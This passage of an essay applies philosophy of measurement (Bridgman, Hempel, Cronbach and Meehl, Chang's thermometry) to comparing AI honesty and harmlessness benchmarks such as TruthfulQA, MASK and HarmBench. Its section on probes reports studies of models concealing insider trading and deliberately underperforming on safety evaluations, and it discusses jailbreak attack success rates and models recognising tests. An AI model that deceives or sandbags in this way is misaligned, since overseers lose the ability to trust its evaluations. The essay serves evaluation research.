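The second step of the argument needs a rule for deciding when two procedures are different. If length measured with a rod and length measured by triangulation are different concepts, then so are lengths measured with two different rods, by two different people, or by one person at two different times. The philosopher L. J. Russell raised this objection in a 1928 review of Bridgman's book, and Green, in *Operationism again*, considers it decisive.

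On this view, safety tests would create new properties even faster. TruthfulQA alone, with its three scoring procedures, would define at least three kinds of honesty. Artificial Analysis's revision of AA-Omniscience would have replaced one property with another, and a model's scores before and after the revision would be unrelated.

The objection also implies that the argument would rule out comparisons it was supposed to allow. Suppose two models are tested on MASK on different days, and the company that supplies the judge model updates it in between. Applied strictly, the argument implies that the two scores measure different properties, so nobody can use them to say which model lied less. If the argument rules out nearly every comparison, it gives evaluators no special reason to avoid comparing TruthfulQA scores with MASK scores.

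Bridgman had a reply. People who measure a house don't record the rod's path through the air, because experience has shown that the path makes no difference. He also allowed one name for two procedures if they give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both can be used. Evaluators could apply this rule to a new judge or a new set of items:

- Artificial Analysis's public and private questions gave almost identical scores, so they can share a name.
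- TruthfulQA's automatic judge usually matched human verdicts. That may be close enough for some purposes, but the check used models from 2021. The judge might do worse on the longer, more carefully hedged answers of a recent model.
- The error rate and the guessing rate need separate names, since they can rank two models in opposite orders.
- TruthfulQA and MASK need separate names too, because they disagree about sincere mistakes.

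This is a workable rule, but Russell's objection also raises the question of why agreement matters. If there is no length apart from the procedures, a match between a length measured by rod and one measured by triangulation means no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure round their belly both reading 37. The comparison is a little unfair because it involves a single match, which is a coincidence. If the two instruments matched on a thousand people, anyone would look for a reason.

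That answer creates a problem for the operationalist, though. If repeated agreement is evidence that two procedures measure the same thing, then that thing isn't identical to either procedure. Bridgman avoided this conclusion by treating agreement as only a practical reason to keep one name. But then he had no explanation for why two procedures that agreed on the last hundred objects should agree on the next one. An evaluator who replaces human judges with an automatic judge needs some reason to expect the two to keep agreeing.

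### What a general concept is for

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected in 1966 that Bridgman's caution would fragment science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning that the growing number of concepts would be "practically unmanageable" and "theoretically endless". Scientists look for a simple account of many phenomena, which they get from laws that connect a few concepts. Three ways of measuring length and three of measuring time would give nine kinds of speed, and every law about speed would need nine versions.

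AI researchers also want concepts that connect different tests. The finding that MASK honesty scores don't improve as models get larger is interesting mainly for what it might indicate about lies outside MASK. xAI suggests that better instruction following improved one of Grok 4.20's safety scores and worsened another, which connects two tests through a trait that neither defines. If every trait were just a score on its own test, it would be hard to say why instruction following should affect the other two scores.

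Hempel's objection is stronger for length than for honesty, because physicists had tested laws about length for centuries, while researchers know few laws about honesty in language models. Bridgman thought scientists had to demonstrate, not assume, that different procedures measure the same thing. So the objection shows what researchers would lose by giving up a general concept of honesty, but not that they have found one.

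Bridgman was also less strict about some concepts than his slogan suggests. Nobody can directly observe the stress inside a solid body, but he called it physically real because several distinct operations can detect it. He denied this status to the electric field, which he thought could be detected only through the force and charge that define it. By that standard, a general property of honesty could count as real if several independent tests detected it.

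### Could a test be a bad test?

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected in 1972 that if a procedure defines a concept, it can't measure that concept badly. Ren and colleagues complain that TruthfulQA measures accuracy more than honesty, but on strict operationalism their complaint makes no sense, because TruthfulQA would measure TruthfulQA-honesty perfectly. A test that asked only for the capital of France would also measure its own kind of honesty perfectly, and the model that always replies "No comment" would be perfectly honest in MASK's sense.

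This view would also make it hard to say that a judge had made a mistake. MASK's automatic judge sometimes disagreed with its creators' own labels. People call these disagreements errors because they think a reply either contradicts the model's belief or doesn't, whatever the judge decides. Green makes a similar point about Bridgman, who distinguished better operations from worse ones. A digital watch can keep better time than a spring-powered one only if time exists independently of the watches.

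An operationalist can still object that calling the geography question an honesty test would mislead readers, because they would take "honesty" in its ordinary sense. But anyone who makes this objection concedes that the word has a meaning that didn't come from any test.

A better reply is that a test that can't be invalid can still be useless. The geography question is almost no help in predicting the things people want to know, such as how often a model will mislead its users. This reply preserves much of the ordinary complaint without assuming a hidden property, but not all of it. TruthfulQA scores may predict quite well how often a model gives true answers to neutral questions. But Ren and colleagues argue that a well-informed model that lies when it has a motive can score higher on the test than an ignorant model that never lies. To call that the wrong result for an honesty test, they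 need an idea of honesty that doesn't come from TruthfulQA.

### Using operational definitions without operationalism

Psychology textbooks still teach students to give operational definitions, although, as Verhaegh notes, few psychologists accept the most radical form of operationalism. A researcher can easily give such definitions without accepting that view. Edward Tolman, who studied learning in rats, defined hunger by the time since the last feeding, but he didn't deny that hunger was a feeling. Other researchers could learn from his definition what he had done, but it didn't cover everything that hunger is.

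When AI evaluators follow the NAAIMES guide, they list what their definition of a property leaves out. A strict operationalist would have nothing to list, because in that view the test fully defines the property.

Bridgman himself retreated from the strict view, admitting in 1938 that his sentence equating concepts with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Chang defends a moderate version, in which measuring is only one way people use a concept, so an operational definition fixes only part of the concept's meaning. In his view, a measurement procedure is valid if it fits well with the other parts of that meaning.

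For honesty, the other parts include the ideas that a sincere mistake isn't a lie and that someone can mislead by leaving things out. TruthfulQA fits badly with the first idea, while MASK fits it well but misses deception by omission. Chang's version therefore explains the complaint against TruthfulQA and a different one against MASK.

Concepts and tests can also improve together. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) describes Chang's account from *Inventing Temperature* (2004), in which scientists start with a rough concept and a crude measure, use the measure to sharpen the concept, and then use the sharper concept to build a better measure, as they did with thermometers. MASK could be one such step beyond TruthfulQA. But Tal doubts that the process will work as well for questionnaires about well-being, where people also have to make ethical judgements about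 what to count. Whether a model lies when it plays a dishonest press officer may also be partly an ethical question, which more test results may not settle.

The moderate version leaves out the first step of the argument for incomparability, because it allows "honest" to mean more than doing well on one procedure. Two procedures may then measure the same property or different ones, and evaluators have to find out which. Bridgman's reason for not assuming that a score holds in untested conditions still applies.

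### When a benchmark changes the concept

The first step could also become true over time. If enough researchers used "honest" to mean "scores well on MASK", the word would come to mean that among them. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that benchmarks can change how a field understands a capability in this way. Researchers treat a good score as evidence of the whole capability, developers build systems to score well, and the field gradually comes to define the capability by what the benchmark can detect.

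This goes further than Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In Goodhart's law, the target stays the same while the measure drifts away from it, but Kalaitzidis argues that the target changes too.

The paper's worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that learn autonomously from the world. One of their tests compares how many trials a system and people need to learn a new task, and another counts how many hours of exposure a system needs to learn language as well as a child. Kalaitzidis objects that a system might do well on both without the continuous feedback from its environment that some theories of learning require. A better test would cut off the feedback and see whether the system learned less. More generally, evaluators should work out what a capability requires and check whether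 a system that doesn't meet those requirements could still pass.

The "No comment" model, a simple check of this kind, gets perfect headline scores on both TruthfulQA and MASK. The check only makes sense if honesty is more than a score, so Kalaitzidis is criticising a situation that a strict operationalist would consider normal.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure whether researchers' definitions have changed over time. The history of honesty tests only partly supports that argument. Developers came to treat TruthfulQA results as evidence of honesty, as the argument would predict. But Ren and colleagues could still object to this and build MASK, so "honesty" hadn't come to mean whatever TruthfulQA measures.

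## The view that a shared property lies behind the tests

Realists about measurement agree with Ren and colleagues that a test of honesty can mismeasure honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, realists think measurement estimates properties that exist independently of the mind. A realist about safety tests holds that two scores are comparable when both depend on one property that neither test defines. TruthfulQA and MASK could then both be imperfect instruments for honesty, as a hand and a thermometer are for heat.

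Realists disagree about what kind of thing such a property is, and so about what would show that two tests share one.

### A cause of the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. By this definition, MASK is valid for honesty if some models are more honest than others and this is part of the reason their scores differ.

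A correlation between a test's scores and a property doesn't show that the test measures that property. Suppose that developers who train their models on more facts also train them to be more honest. Scores on a geography quiz would then correlate with honesty, but the quiz wouldn't measure honesty. If a developer made a model more honest without teaching it any geography, its quiz score would stay the same. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how a property produces the scores rather than how it relates to other properties.

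On this account, the attribute doesn't have to be the only cause of the scores. Evasion and missing beliefs also raise MASK scores, but MASK could still be a valid test of honesty as long as honesty affects the scores too.

The harder requirement is that the attribute exists. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or the addition of two numbers. Equating a model's reasoning with its behaviour, as a defender of the causal account might, makes it hard to see what the cause is, since good behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't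 cause good behaviour on another.

### A tendency that may never show itself

A wine glass is fragile even if it sits safely on a shelf for a century, because it would break if someone hit it hard enough. Philosophers call fragility a *disposition*, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions occur. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the properties people care about in AI systems are dispositions too. They write one as a conditional probability:

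p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, π is the context and θ stands for the unobserved properties of the system. The disposition is a capability, such as skill at arithmetic, if the probability changes with the difficulty of the task, and a propensity, such as honesty under pressure, if it changes with the incentives.

To measure a disposition, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Form a hypothesis about which features of the context affect the behaviour.
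2. Define and measure those features independently of how the system performs.
3. Vary the features and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

Voudouris and colleagues complain that ordinary benchmarks skip all three. They compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in several tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, then counting how many react. If five out of eight react, the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher figure, but so would the same tea tested with more sensitive objects.

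The dispositional account can explain why two honesty tests disagree. Suppose an evaluator sorts prompts into low-pressure and high-pressure groups by how much a model stands to gain from a lie. Model E lies in 5% of low-pressure cases and 80% of high-pressure cases, while Model F lies in 30% of both. On a test with 80 low-pressure prompts and 20 high-pressure ones, E lies 20% of the time and F 30%. On a second test with the proportions reversed, E lies 65% of the time and F 30%. The tests rank the models in opposite orders, but an evaluator who knows how often each model lies at each level of pressure can predict all four scores from the mix of prompts.

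Voudouris and colleagues therefore hold that people can meaningfully compare two systems that have never faced the same contexts. They also hope to draw conclusions about contexts too dangerous to test, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart. Bridgman would have wanted evidence for any such extrapolation. Extrapolating depends on knowing which features of the context matter, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that AI researchers don't yet have a mature theory of this.

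The paper's own example shows how easily a test can measure a different property from the one intended. The example is meant to measure a model's propensity to give honest answers under pressure, but the behaviour it records is whether the model gives disallowed advice, which most people would call a test of harmlessness. A model could refuse every such request and still lie about its reasons for refusing.

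### What a model could do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin explain only capabilities. They argue, roughly, that a model is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", a word they use without assuming that models are agents.

Their running example is whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have the ability but fail a test because the light is bad, or lack it but pass because he has memorised every vase in the test. Similarly, a model told to answer 57 to any question will give the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, but this doesn't show whether it can add.

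Harding and Sharadin also argue that a benchmark can't be part of the definition of a capability. Most capabilities that interest people have no benchmark, and a benchmark's tasks always differ somewhat from the ones a model is given in use.

This account suits situational awareness better than honesty. Needham and colleagues asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test, which came close to getting the models to try to tell. A model could do well there and still score near zero on xAI's count of unprompted remarks, because it can recognize a test but seldom says so. Honesty depends on what a model does rather than what it could do, so a model that would tell the truth if it tried, but lies anyway, is clearly dishonest.

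Both papers also discuss what has the disposition or capability. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters, and treat prompts, sampling settings and filters as background conditions. Voudouris and colleagues allow other choices if the evaluator states them, and point out that a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile. Refusal rates for a bare model and for a product with a content filter could both be good measurements of harmlessness, but they would measure it in two different systems.

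### A place in a network of laws

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl wrote that making clear what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking laws of a theory a *nomological network*. Some of these laws connect a construct to things people can observe, and others connect it to other constructs.

They illustrate this with an invented test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on the test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation alone could mean that the test measures academic ambition. But scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, though one would expect them to if the test measured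 ambition. The evidence that the test measures anxiety is the whole pattern of correlations, including the weak ones.

A defender of this view can use the network to answer the operationalist. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the laws connect both to the same construct, even if nobody has used both on the same object. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, although no instrument can measure both. They are confident that these are the same property because they have evidence for the laws that connect the two measurements.

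Freiesleben recommends this approach for language models because it gives constructs a meaning without requiring them to exist inside the model. It may even be easier to apply to models than to people, because researchers can run as many benchmarks as they like on the same model, while psychologists can rarely give the same person dozens of tests. Researchers would draw up the network before building any tests, then check that the scores correlate where the theory predicts a relation and not where it predicts none.

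A network for honesty might include the expectation that honesty is separate from knowledge. Evaluators could then check whether TruthfulQA scores rise when a model learns more facts but is otherwise unchanged. If the scores rise, the test partly measures knowledge.

Building such a network takes a lot of work, and psychologists have mostly not done it. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl advised, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. For reasoning, Freiesleben proposes starting from an established theory of human abilities, but offers no equivalent for honesty.

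People also have to accept the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test is valid will convince the other that it isn't. The dispute over role-play in MASK is a disagreement of this kind.

### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose two honesty tests correlate at 0.9 across fifty models. On the network account, this is good evidence that they measure one property, provided the theory predicted the correlation and the tests don't also correlate with things they shouldn't. On the causal account, the correlation only suggests this, because better training in general could have raised both scores. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Voudouris and colleagues would want to know how each score changes with the incentives,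 which a correlation between averages doesn't show.

Freiesleben replies to Borsboom that a common cause, if it exists, will produce correlations, so a fit with the network is at least necessary. But without a common cause, a fit gives less reason to expect the tests to agree about the next model. Bridgman left the same problem open when he treated agreement between procedures as a convenience.

The accounts also differ on whether researchers need to look inside a model. Voudouris and colleagues think they don't, since people can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing why glass breaks. A follower of Borsboom has more reason to look, because the process that leads from honesty to a score runs through the model's internal computations. A supporter of the network account need not be a realist. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that researchers at best adopt a construct and never demonstrate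 that it is correct.

### What carries over from one test to another

Suppose honesty is a real property, a model has an amount h of it between 0 and 1, and scores on two tests depend only on h. A model scores h on the first test and h² on the second. Both scores rise with h, so if model A is more honest than model B, A scores higher on both tests. An evaluator who has run both models on one test therefore knows which would score higher on the other.

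Comparing scores across the two tests can still rank A and B in the wrong order, even though both tests measure honesty perfectly. If A has an honesty of 0.8 and takes the squared test, it scores 0.64. If B has an honesty of 0.7 and takes the plain test, it scores 0.70 and looks more honest than A.

Gaps between scores don't carry over either. Three models with honesty of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are evenly spaced on the plain test, but on the squared test they score 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the general rule, which the psychologist Stanley Stevens developed in the 1940s:

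| What the reader wants to compare | What the conversion between scales may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Anything, as long as higher stays higher | Squaring a score between 0 and 1 |
| Sizes of gaps | Multiply and add a constant | Celsius to Fahrenheit |
| Ratios | Multiply only | Inches to centimetres |

Recovering absolute levels of h requires knowing the exact function each test applies to it. The squared test squares h, so taking the square root of A's score of 0.64 gives 0.8. Linking methods try to estimate these functions from data.

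Both OpenAI and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra hallucinates less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but by very different margins. This could easily happen if the two tests measure one property but their scores depend on it in different ways, or if they measure two different properties that both improved.

### When something else differs too

Real tests rarely measure only one property. Suppose model A has an honesty of 0.6 and a skill of 0.9, while model B has an honesty of 0.7 and a skill of 0.2. If one test measures only honesty and another averages honesty and skill, B scores higher on the first test and A scores higher on the second, by 0.75 to 0.45.

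| | Honesty | Skill | Pure honesty test | Averaging test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Model B is more honest, but model A scores much higher on the averaging test. Both tests measure honesty validly in Borsboom's sense, since more honesty causes a higher score on each, yet they rank the models in opposite orders. A shared property therefore does not guarantee that two tests will agree even on the order of the models.

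Making honesty count for more helps only slowly. If the test gives honesty a weight of w and skill a weight of 1 − w, A's lead is

0.7 × (1 − w) − 0.1 × w

This stays positive until w reaches 0.875. A test could be 85% honesty and 15% skill and still rank the less honest model first, because A's advantage in skill is seven times B's advantage in honesty.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing only models with equal skill, or by measuring skill separately and removing its effect. Doubling A's average and subtracting its skill gives 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, and the same calculation for B gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. But to do this calculation, the evaluator has to know the weights, which published tests don't include.

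Psychologists call the condition that the averaging test breaks *measurement invariance*. A test has it if the scores depend on the property in the same way for everyone who takes the test:

P(score | honesty, model) = P(score | honesty)

Once someone knows how honest a model is, knowing which model it is should not help them predict its score. On the averaging test, knowing the model helps a great deal, because model A scores 0.75 and an equally honest model with model B's skill would score 0.40.

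Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. Invariance means that a test relates to the property it measures in the same way in each group. When it fails, either the test is flawed or the property itself differs between the groups. They are mainly worried about the use of human personality and intelligence tests on language models. Such a test may give a score for a property the model lacks, just as a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number although the robot has no pulse. Their argument also applies to comparisons between models, which can differ in size, training and how readily they follow instructions.

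### How thermometers came to share a scale

Temperature is a good case for realists because the instruments disagreed at first. NYU notes on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry reproduce the readings of three thermometers, all set to 0 °C where water freezes and 100 °C where it boils:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

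The thermometers put these five points in the same order but show different gaps between them. A water thermometer gets even the order wrong near freezing, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C.

Choosing the right liquid for a thermometer was a circular problem. The best liquid would expand evenly as the temperature rises, but testing for that requires a thermometer that already works.

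Scientists had to work even to establish fixed points for thermometers. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, retells Chang's account of Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher from Geneva who shook a flask of water for four weeks to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually found that steam gave a steadier reference point than boiling water, at a specified pressure and in a suitable vessel. Chang concluded that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured".

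In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If temperature is a single quantity, an object can't have two temperatures at once. Thermometers of the same type should therefore agree with each other even when their makers change details that shouldn't matter. Regnault's mercury thermometers failed this test, because those made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures. His air thermometers passed, staying within about 0.3 °C of each other when he filled them with air at different densities.

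As further NYU notes point out, Regnault didn't show that air expands evenly. Thermometers that agree with each other can all be wrong in the same way. His comparisons also went up to only about 340 °C.

More support came when methods with little in common gave similar results. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which uses an electrical effect between two metals. The results agreed at around −40 °C. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat engines, and his work with James Joule connected that scale to real gas thermometers. By then scientists could explain why thermometers with different liquids gave different readings, and correct for it.

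An operationalist could read this history as a series of sensible choices, in which scientists preferred air because it was consistent and then gave one name to the procedures that matched. Granados Mateo reports that Chang himself doesn't regard measurement as a passive reading of nature's scale. But nobody could choose whether Pouillet's methods would converge, and realists can explain that they did so because they all responded to temperature.

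### Could honesty have a thermometer?

Evaluators can already run Regnault's test on an honesty benchmark by changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the judge model, the wording or the subject of the questions, and checking whether the scores hold steady. One such result is the match between AA-Omniscience's public and private scores. Like the agreement between air thermometers, it shows only that the measurements are consistent.

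Fixed points are harder to find. An evaluator could try to create them by training one model to lie about 10% of the facts it knows and another to lie about 50%. A good test should measure both rates correctly. But a model trained to meet a quota of lies may behave quite differently from one that lies to protect an employer, and people who don't count role-play as lying might not count lies told to meet a quota either.

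Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers then turned out to give more regular results, such as steady melting points, and the theory of moving molecules explained why they worked. People now trust thermometers over touch, for example when a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one but both measure the same temperature. Honesty tests haven't reached this stage. With MASK, researchers still use human labels to correct the automatic judge. To trust the judge over the labels, they would need a theory of why models lie that explains more than people's judgements do.

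The largest difference between honesty and temperature is that lying, as Ren and colleagues define it, requires a belief. If language models have no beliefs, then on the causal account there is no such honesty for MASK to measure, just as there is no heartbeat for the heart-rate monitor to measure on the robot arm. On the dispositional account, an evaluator could define honesty without referring to belief, as a tendency to give the same answer under pressure as in a neutral conversation, which is close to what MASK records. But under that definition, a parrot that always repeated the same false sentence would count as perfectly honest.

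### Looking for lies inside the model

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by detecting beliefs or lies in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to distinguish the activations behind honest statements from those behind dishonest ones.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested this on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One of their training sets for the probes contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. They tried the probes on quite different cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. At a threshold where a probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The team still judged this performance insufficient for a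 robust defence.

Probes have also missed whole types of lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collected lies and honest responses from four models and tested several detection methods on them, including some that use activations. The methods did especially badly when a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied, which is when an evaluator would most want to examine the model's internals.

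Even with an accurate probe, counting the responses it flags as deceptive can rank models' honesty wrongly. Suppose a model deceives in 100 of 100,000 responses. A probe that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 1,094 responses, 999 of them wrongly. A second model that never deceives, but has 1.5% of its responses wrongly flagged, would get 1,500 flags and look less honest. Researchers also have to train a separate probe for each model, because the same activation means different things in different models. Measurement invariance is therefore no easier to establish with probes than with behavioural tests.

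An operationalist will say that a probe is just another procedure. Its training examples are items, the people or rules that labelled them are judges, and the weighted sum of activations is a formula. It defines probe-honesty, just as MASK defines MASK-honesty. Harding and Sharadin unintentionally support this argument when they note that an evaluator can define success by a model's internal states as well as by its outputs, so a probe can be an operational definition like any other.

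The realist can accept that a probe is a procedure and ask whether it agrees with other procedures. Bridgman applied the same standard to the stress inside a solid body, and a probe differs from a questionnaire about as much as a thermocouple differs from an alcohol thermometer. Researchers can also intervene on the models, as Ren and colleagues did when they raised honesty scores on MASK by altering models' internal representations. This is the kind of evidence Borsboom's account calls for. It would be stronger if the same change also reduced lying on very different tests, without changing what the models know or how readily they evade.

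Probes aren't yet independent enough of behavioural tests to serve as a separate check on them. Someone has to label a probe's training examples as honest or deceptive, usually by looking at what the model was told to do and what it wrote. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. If the labels come from one disputed definition of lying, a probe may match that definition only because it was trained on it.

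## The view that an agreed definition is enough

Some researchers think two AI safety scores are comparable if both are good estimates of clearly defined quantities and it makes sense to compare those quantities. They want AI evaluators to work as economists do when comparing countries' gross domestic products. Economists agree on what counts as output, in which period and within which borders, and then try to estimate the total accurately. They do this without first settling whether an economy has an inner property called health.

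This view is close to operationalism, but it separates the definition from the procedure. Someone who has defined "harmful response" in advance can check the judge's ratings against that definition and say that the judge made a mistake, which a strict operationalist can't do.

### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has four levels:

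1. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word, including meanings that conflict.
2. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition chosen from these. It states which observable things count and how they add up to an amount.
3. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure for finding and counting those things, with its judges, instructions and formula.
4. The *measurements* are the numbers that come out.

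Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might limit the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might then draw on social psychology and linguistics to list patterns that make a text demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text in a response as the number of times these patterns occur. These steps are all part of the definition, and the team decides only afterwards whether linguists, members of the groups, crowdworkers or a classifier will do the counting.

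The definition has to explain how the concept "either causes or is defined by" what people observe. This wording lets realists and operationalists use the same framework. A realist can say that a bias in the model causes demeaning patterns, and an operationalist can say that the patterns are all that "demeaning" means here.

Separating the definition from the instrument also shows people what they are arguing about. Suppose an index of democracy gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for a year in the 1990s. One critic says that the researchers misread the election records, and another says that a measure of democracy should include social equality. Checking the records can help resolve the first objection but not the second, which is about what democracy means. Wallach and colleagues call the first kind of debate operational and the second conceptual. In their example, a bug that leaves one pattern out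 of the total is an operational problem, while the objection that the list has no entry for slurs, or for calling disabled people "inspirational", is conceptual.

If two tests share a definition and their scores differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the test procedures must be faulty. That conclusion doesn't follow when the definitions differ, as they do for TruthfulQA and MASK.

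Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, came with only broad definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

### What an attack success rate estimates

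HarmBench and many other tests of harmlessness report an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two such rates can be compared.

Suppose researchers try two attack methods on one model, and the first succeeds 65% of the time and the second 40%. Those figures correctly describe the experiment. The claim that the first method works better in general goes beyond the experiment, just as researchers go beyond a drug trial when they use its survival rates of 65% and 40% to support a claim about other patients. Calling the drug with the higher survival rate "superior" is a broader claim still, since it might have worse side effects.

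What people really want to compare, then, is a pair of *estimands*, the exact quantities that the two rates are estimates of. Chouldechova and colleagues define an estimand for this kind of test by three things:

- **The success criterion** states which responses count as harmful.
- **The distribution of requests** states which harmful requests are of interest and how common each kind is.
- **The conditions** cover everything else that affects the outcome, such as what the attacker knows and can do.

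The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same request. Once all of this is fixed, the estimand is a probability:

α = P(the response meets the criterion)

for a request drawn from the distribution, under the stated conditions. A benchmark's prompts stand in for the distribution, and its judge stands in for the criterion. Either may be a poor substitute.

Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, would be sound evidence for the claim someone wants to make. Judging a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate would fail this condition. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately estimates its estimand. A confidence interval doesn't establish either condition.

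### One try or twenty

The rule for combining attempts can change a rate enormously. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain request 10% of the time, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one harmful response in *k* tries is

1 − 0.9^*k*

| Tries | Chance of at least one harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

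If every request in a test behaves like this one, an evaluator who tries each request once will report an attack success rate of about 10%. An evaluator who tries each request 20 times and counts any success will report about 88%. Both figures are correct for the same model, though one is almost nine times the other.

Published comparisons have made this mistake. In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method on one of Meta's Llama 2 models and 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the established method had one. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method is better.

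The formula can't convert an average single-try rate into a rate for many tries, because the result also depends on how the harmful responses are spread over the requests. Suppose model G has a 10% chance of responding harmfully to any request on each try, while model H always responds harmfully to one request in ten and never to the rest. Both have a single-try rate of 10%. With 20 tries at each request, G's rate rises to 88% and H's stays at 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they reran part of the 2023 experiment. Across most settings of the model, the single-try rate stayed near 20%, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries varied a great deal, because the settings changed how the successes were spread over the requests.

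GPT-4o looks more like H than G on MASK, where the share of prompts on which it lied at least once rose only from 44.5% in one run to 63.0% over ten. If it had lied 44.5% of the time on every prompt, it would have lied at least once in ten runs on more than 99% of them. Its lies must have been concentrated on some of the prompts.

The single-try rate suits a question about ordinary users, who mostly ask once, and the repeated-try rate suits a question about a determined attacker. Either can work, as long as both reports use the same rule and state it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. Readers usually can't correct the comparison unless the researchers recorded every attempt.

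### Why the same procedure isn't enough

The natural remedy of making everyone use the same items, judge and formula doesn't guarantee valid measurements. If a developer trains a new model on text that happens to include a benchmark's questions, the benchmark won't measure that model the way it measured the old one, even though the test hasn't changed.

The judge can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the same judge marks both with 80% accuracy. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The expected score is

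(share of harmful responses caught × α) + (share of harmless responses flagged × (1 − α))

The first model therefore scores 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%, and the second scores 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%. The models are equally safe, but the second looks much worse because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes about it. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates for each model can correct the scores by subtracting the false-flag rate, then dividing by the difference between the correct-flag rate and the false-flag rate. For both models, this gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 50%.

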